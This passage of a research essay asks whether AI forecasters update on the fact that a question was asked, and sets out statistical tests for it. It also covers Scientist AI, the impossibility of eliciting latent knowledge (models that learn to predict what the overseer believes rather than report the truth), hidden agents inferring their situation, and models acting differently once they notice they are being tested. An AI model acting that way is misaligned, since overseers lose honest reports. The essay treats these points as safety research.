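In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to counterfactual questions of this kind. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption "nobody will read this" is false. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, the answer describes a situation different from the reader's.

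In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. A forecast of 10 per cent would discourage everyone enough to make it accurate, and forecasts of 80 and 90 per cent would also be self-fulfilling. She wants to know what will happen now that she has asked, so a forecast that assumes nobody will read it is of little use to her. But an oracle that gives a self-fulfilling forecast has to choose among several. Its expected loss under the Brier score would be 0.09 at either 10 or 90 per cent, so the score gives it no reason to choose the forecast that makes her likely to succeed.

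Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no choice about what to report. The rule picks the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the whole set or any part of it. Such a set always exists. Suppose the oracle may report only intervals, and people's reaction to a range always lies within the span of their reactions to the single values in it. The interval then runs from the probability of success with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the startup had a 40 per cent chance with no forecast, the interval would be 10 to 40 per cent.

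That answer may disappoint the founder, since it leaves out the two outcomes she hopes for. Heitzig also offers a wider set, from 10 to 90 per cent in this example, that includes every self-fulfilling value.

The objection is good when people will act on a forecast and their actions affect the outcome. It is much weaker against question-independent beliefs. The auditor also knows that the assumption "I didn't ask" is false, but she wants the answer anyway because she plans to add her own evidence to it, and 2 per cent is the right starting point for doing so.

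### Does Scientist AI treat a query as evidence?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI called Scientist AI, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without having goals. It would answer each query with no memory of earlier ones. They worry that a hidden agent inside the system could still work out its situation from the wording of a question. They suggest leaving any mention of the AI out of the query, or telling the AI to assume that it is cut off from the world.

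Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the system's target more exactly. A user gives the Predictor a statement y and some context x to take as true. Its answer should approach

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is a prior over possible worlds and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The formula conditions on the context and the data, but not on the fact that somebody chose to ask about y. It follows that a perfect Predictor would give the auditor 2 per cent. If she wanted 29, she could add a sentence to the context saying that she had picked out this supplier to ask about. She could have either belief, and she would decide which.

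The design avoids the limit on payments because its training objective compares each of the Predictor's answers with the posterior probability Pₙ, not with how the user's question turned out. The prior and the data determine Pₙ before anyone asks. Asking more often about suspicious suppliers would make errors about them count for more, but it wouldn't change the right answer, whereas the auditor's choices did change it under log loss on her past questions.

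The dataset can still contain records of questions. Bengio and colleagues want almost all text to enter it as a record that someone said something, such as "the auditor asked about supplier A on 3 May". The Predictor could learn from these records that the auditor's questions often concern frauds, without assuming that the current query is one of them. The model also includes variables for which statement was selected as each record, so a record's presence in the data can be evidence. Grünwald and Halpern likewise recommend conditioning on the speaker's choice to say something as well as on its content.

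Whether a trained system would behave this way is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for turning text into such records but don't provide a complete method. They also assume that the Predictor will converge on its target, but only for queries users are likely to make, so its answers to unusual queries could remain badly wrong. Their 2026 design trains the Predictor from scratch, but the short-term plan from 2025 adapts existing language models, which were trained on a great deal of human conversation and may have learned from it why people ask questions.

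The system's guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make some specified harm more likely, and the context for that estimate may also include earlier queries. That seems sensible, because someone who asks how a supplier's payment system works, then who approves its transfers, then when that person is on holiday, has revealed something about his plans. The auditor would only have to keep this history out of the context when she asked for her 2 per cent.

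The design treats the Predictor's released answers as interventions, so releasing one can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. When several answers would be self-fulfilling, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between them using published criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig suggests the set-valued rule for this step because it needs no such judgement.

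### What the latent-knowledge theorem adds

Developers sometimes want an AI to tell them things they can't check. The problem of training it to report its beliefs about these things honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee honest reports.

In one example, developers train an AI to say whether computer code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. The AI might report what it believes about the code, or it might predict what the engineer will think. If the engineer never makes a mistake during training, these two possible AIs give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They give different answers later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another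 may produce either one. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the AI can learn, every fully capable AI will predict what the engineer will think.

The limit on payments concerned two experts who had different beliefs but the same expected payment. Friedl and colleagues consider two AIs that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, and their reasoning shows a weakness in training on random questions. Suppose the auditor trains a model only on randomly drawn suppliers and marks every answer correctly. One model might ignore why a question was asked. Another might take the reason into account each time, but correctly infer nothing from a random question. Both would answer 2 per cent throughout training. When the auditor starts asking about suppliers she suspects, the first would still answer 2 per cent, but the second would answer 29 per cent.

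By the theorem, either model could result, but they aren't necessarily equally likely. A small model trained only on random questions has had no reason to learn about motives, whereas a large language model has probably learned a good deal about them before this training starts. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use information from inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues hope researchers will try these.

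Even a complete solution might not give the auditor what she wants. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable given everything it observes when it answers, including the question. If a supplier has a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent before the question, and the auditor is twenty times as likely to ask about a fraudulent supplier as an honest one, her asking raises the chance to 83 per cent. An AI that knows her policy and is honest in this sense will therefore tell her that the supplier is fraudulent.

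## Testing whether an AI's answers depend on being asked

When the auditor asks random questions, a model that ignores her reasons for asking gives the same answers as one that takes them into account. She wants to know which kind of model she has before she asks about a supplier she suspects. She can find out by experiment, without looking inside the model and mostly without knowing which suppliers are frauds.

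Nobody seems to have published a direct test that gives a language model the same question once as a random draw and once as somebody's choice. But researchers have measured how consistent language models are and how easily wording sways them. Their results show which other causes of a difference between the two answers a test has to rule out.

### Adding up separate answers

Suppose exactly one of four suppliers forged an invoice, and nothing in their files points to any of them. The auditor asks about each one in a separate session, so the model never sees her other questions. If it ignores the asking, it answers 25 per cent each time. If it thinks she is twice as likely to ask about the forger as about an innocent supplier, it answers 40 per cent each time, and the four answers add up to 160 per cent. For n equally likely suppliers and a likelihood ratio of L, the total is

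nL / (L + n − 1).

She can solve this for L, then repeat the test with ten suppliers, where a ratio of 2 would give a total of 182 per cent. If the two totals imply very different ratios, something else is probably affecting the answers.

Language models often fail such checks for other reasons. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put logically related questions to models in separate queries. They counted a pair of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58 per cent of pairs about an event and its opposite. It also failed on 56 per cent of pairs in which one question only reworded the other, although rewording a question hardly changes what it reveals about the asker.

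Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it separately for the probability of each outcome in sets of three or more, where exactly one outcome had to happen. The average squared gap between the total of the probabilities and 1 was 0.224, or a typical miss of 47 percentage points. For an event and its opposite, the typical miss was 22 points. Averaging ten runs removed only about 42 per cent of the inconsistency, so much of it isn't random noise. An asking effect would mostly push the totals above 1, but squaring the gaps hides their direction, so any repeat of the study should also report the totals themselves.

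*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) comes close to measuring inconsistency without an asking effect. The study asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, asking about only one range per session. It is hard to see what the choice of range could reveal about the stock. Making a typical set of answers coherent would still mean changing at least one of them by 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and by 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent.

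When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. An asking effect would also disappear if the auditor asked about every supplier at once, so she can't use this comparison to determine whether she is seeing an asking effect or inconsistency.

Answers that add up to 100 per cent don't rule out an asking effect either. A model might put the probability of fraud at 2 per cent before being asked, but treat "Is this supplier fraudulent?" and "Is this supplier honest?" as equally strong signs that the asker is suspicious. Either question could then raise its probability of fraud to 29 per cent, so it would answer 29 per cent to the first and 71 per cent to the second.

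### Changing the order

The auditor can also ask about all the suppliers in one conversation, rotating the order so that each comes first equally often. Bob's answers to the ten lottery players fell from 53 to 10 per cent as more of them stopped at his desk. If a model makes the same inference, its answers should fall similarly as the auditor asks about more suppliers, whichever comes first.

A model might also lower its later answers because its earlier ones in the same session already add up to too much. To separate the two causes, she can announce at the start that she will ask about all ten. Bob would then have said 10 per cent throughout, but a model that starts too high and corrects itself would still lower its later answers. The order shouldn't matter if she asks each question in a separate session. If it does, the sessions may be sharing a memory.

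### Changing only where the question came from

A better test keeps the supplier's file and the question the same and changes one sentence. In one version, the prompt states that a computer drew this supplier at random from the full list. In the other, it states that the auditor chose to ask about this supplier. Each version goes to a fresh session. If q is the model's answer, then

ln[q/(1 − q)] when chosen − ln[q/(1 − q)] when drawn = ln L.

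The auditor doesn't need to know the model's earlier belief, because it cancels when she divides the odds from one answer by the odds from the other. If the model answers 6 per cent for the random draw and 12 per cent for her choice, the odds rise from 0.064 to 0.136. The model is treating her as about 2.1 times as likely to ask about a given fraudulent supplier as about a given honest one. She needs this ratio to undo the update in its answers. She should also run a version that doesn't say how the supplier was chosen, because that is how she normally asks. If the answer is again close to 12 per cent, the model has been treating her ordinary questions as evidence.

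How many suppliers does she need? Let σ be the standard deviation, across suppliers, of the difference in log odds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ratio L at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she needs about

N = 7.85·σ² / (ln L)²

suppliers, each asked about once in both versions. (The formula runs slightly low for very small samples.)

| Ratio the model assigns | 2% becomes | 50% becomes | Suppliers needed if σ = 0.5 | Suppliers needed if σ = 1 |
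|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 67% | 5 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 60% | 12 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 2.4% | 55% | 60 | 237 |
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 52% | 217 | 865 |

If she tests 48 suppliers and finds an average difference of 0.76 with a σ of 1, her 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 1.6 to 2.8.

Adding suppliers usually helps more than repeating questions. Suppose σ² is 1, of which 0.36 comes from random variation between runs and 0.64 from real differences between suppliers. To detect a ratio of 1.5, she needs 48 suppliers and 96 answers if she asks once per version. If she asks ten times per version, she needs only 33 suppliers but 660 answers. Repeats may help even less, because Andrews and Sarkar found that 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five runs.

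Rounding matters when fraud is rare. If a model answers in whole percentages, the smallest increase it can report from 1 per cent is to 2 per cent, which looks like a doubling. An answer of zero has no finite log odds. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which would help here too.

She also needs several wordings of each version. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using the same 100 questions. The average forecast ranged from 42.7 to 47.9 per cent depending on the prompt, an odds ratio of 1.23, though none of the prompts was meant to give any information about the events. An odds ratio of 1.2 from a single pair of wordings is therefore weak evidence, however many suppliers she tests.

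The closest published experiment varies the source of a statement rather than the source of a question. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a hypothesis about an everyday scene was. In separate sessions, the models also received a new sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. The prompt introduced it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 model set-ups, new sentences moved the answers in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, sentences introduced as hearsay moved the answers 2.0 to 8.9 points less than sentences introduced as something learned.

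Current models therefore respond to how information reached them. But hearsay also made some models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which trusting the source less wouldn't explain. Sample size also mattered. For the small model Qwen3-8B, a difference of about 2 points was statistically significant with 240 pairs of scenes and hypotheses, but a similar difference in a subset of 120 was not.

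### A simulated case with a known answer

The origin test measures what the model infers, but not whether the inference is sound. To test soundness, the auditor can invent a case in which she knows the right answer. She tells the model that 200 of 10,000 suppliers are fraudulent, how someone came to ask about a particular supplier, and that it has no other information about that supplier. The table shows how different kinds of model would answer.

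| How the question arose | Sound inference | Takes any chosen question as a warning | Defers to stated opinions | Ignores the asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer drew the supplier at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The auditor asks about 60% of frauds and 3% of honest suppliers | 29% | Above 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The auditor asks about 3% of frauds and 60% of honest suppliers | 0.1% | Above 2% | 2% | 2% |
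| A clerk picked the first name in the alphabet, knows nothing about it and guesses 30% | 2% | Above 2% | Above 2% | 2% |

The reversed policy in the third row is especially useful, because a sound inference lowers the answer there. An incoherent model's answers would move up or down regardless of the policy. A model may also update in the right direction but not far enough. If it answers 8 per cent in the second row, its log odds have moved a little under half as far as the evidence warrants.

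Whether 2 or 29 per cent is the right answer depends on which belief the auditor asks for. She can ask for the fraud rate among all suppliers and then among those she asks about, to see whether the model distinguishes the two. If it does so in the simulated case but its answers to ordinary questions don't change with where the questions come from, it can account for asking policies but doesn't do so unprompted.

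The test includes a clerk because models often defer to people who know nothing. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast. In one note, the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but gave a gut feeling of "around 70%", which caused one of the largest increases in incoherence. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect.

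Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested 16 model configurations on counterintuitive probability problems, with and without a wrong answer presented as the user's opinion. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 11 per cent when the user gave only the answer and by 34 per cent when the user also gave another model's argument for it, and every configuration was affected. *FramingQA* (2026) finds that good accuracy on each version of a question doesn't guarantee stable answers when the phrasing implies a different view.

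Reading the model's reasoning won't settle whether it deferred. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can check a suggested answer and explicitly reject it, yet still let it determine the final answer. It is safer to compare the model's answers to an informed asker and an ignorant one, because only the informed asker's choice of question is evidence.

### Monty Hall with a different host

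The Monty Hall puzzle offers a similar test, because the right answer depends on how the host chooses a door. If the host knows where the car is and tosses a coin whenever he can choose between two goat doors, then after he reveals a goat, the contestant's own door hides the car with probability one third. If he chooses between goat doors in some other way, the probability can be anything from zero to one half. In the "Monty Fall" version, which *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) credits to Rosenthal, the host slips on a banana peel and reveals the goat by accident, so the probability is one half. A model that has memorised "one third" gets only the coin-toss version right.

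In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 96 test cases with exact answers, including Monty Hall with an informed host and with one who opens a door at random. They tested small, fast models designed to choose between fixed options. With the informed host, the correct probability for the contestant's own door is 33 per cent. Their model gave it 42 per cent and a rival, Jev, gave it 18. Both models correctly favoured switching, but their probabilities were off by 9 and 15 percentage points. The auditor could mistake the same kind of error in her test for a change in the likelihood ratio, so she should compare each model's answers under different policies instead of judging a single answer.

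Avena and colleagues changed the prize instead of the host. In their version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. He opens a door at random from those the contestant didn't choose that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, he was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had an even chance of doing so. The contestant's door therefore hides the valuable sheep with probability

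(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3,

and staying is right. Several models still recommended switching, as in the familiar puzzle. Across a set of famous paradoxes, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average when Avena and colleagues disguised the problem. These were models such as ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and newer ones may do better.

Models can also change a problem to fit a familiar version. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example in which the rabbits in Fibonacci's puzzle are permanently infertile, but a reasoning model treats them as temporarily infertile and lets them multiply as usual. It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses famous puzzles edited to be trivial, but the people who edited them were instructed to check that large models still got the new versions wrong. Puzzles selected this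 way show that the mistake happens, but make it look more common than it is.

If the model recognises that it is being tested, the auditor's results can be distorted in either direction. A model that notices the question resembles a textbook problem may apply Bayes' rule to her asking policy more carefully than it would in ordinary work. If it suspects that she invented the supplier, it may disbelieve both sentences about the question's origin and give the same answer each time. She would then wrongly conclude that it ignores how questions are chosen.

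She can reduce the risk by using real supplier files in their usual format and mixing the test questions with routine ones. She should also draw some suppliers at random and choose others herself, so that the prompts can truthfully state how each was selected. The two groups will then differ in more than how they were selected, so for each supplier she should compare the AI's answers with and without that statement in the prompt.
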